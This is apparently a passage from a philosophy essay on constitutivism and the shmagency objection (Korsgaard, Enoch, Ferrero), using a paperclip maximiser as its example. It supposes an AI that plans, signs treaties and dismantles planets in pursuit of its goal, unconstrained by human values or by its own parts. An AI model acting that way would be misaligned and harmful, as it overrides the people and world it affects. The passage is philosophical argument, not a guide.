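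Korsgaard could say that the maximiser therefore isn't really an agent. It would then be a shmagent, and Ferrero's reply to Enoch is little help against it. His reply works against someone who challenges us to justify morality, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't need to challenge anyone. It can predict, plan, sign treaties and take planets apart without asking whether it has a reason to be an agent. If we didn't call its civilisation a society of agents, we would have to ask whether a large society of shmagents needs human values, and the answer would be the same.

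An agent needs enough internal coordination to carry out a plan. Whether this involves cooperation depends on its parts. Employees can cooperate because they could choose not to, while lines of code have no such choice. The parts also limit the agent's goals only if they have goals of their own and some way to resist. A paperclip company whose workers can resign has to offer them decent pay and bearable conditions, so their values affect how it makes paperclips, even if not what it makes. The parts of a paperclip maximiser have no other goals and cannot leave, so they place no such limits on it.
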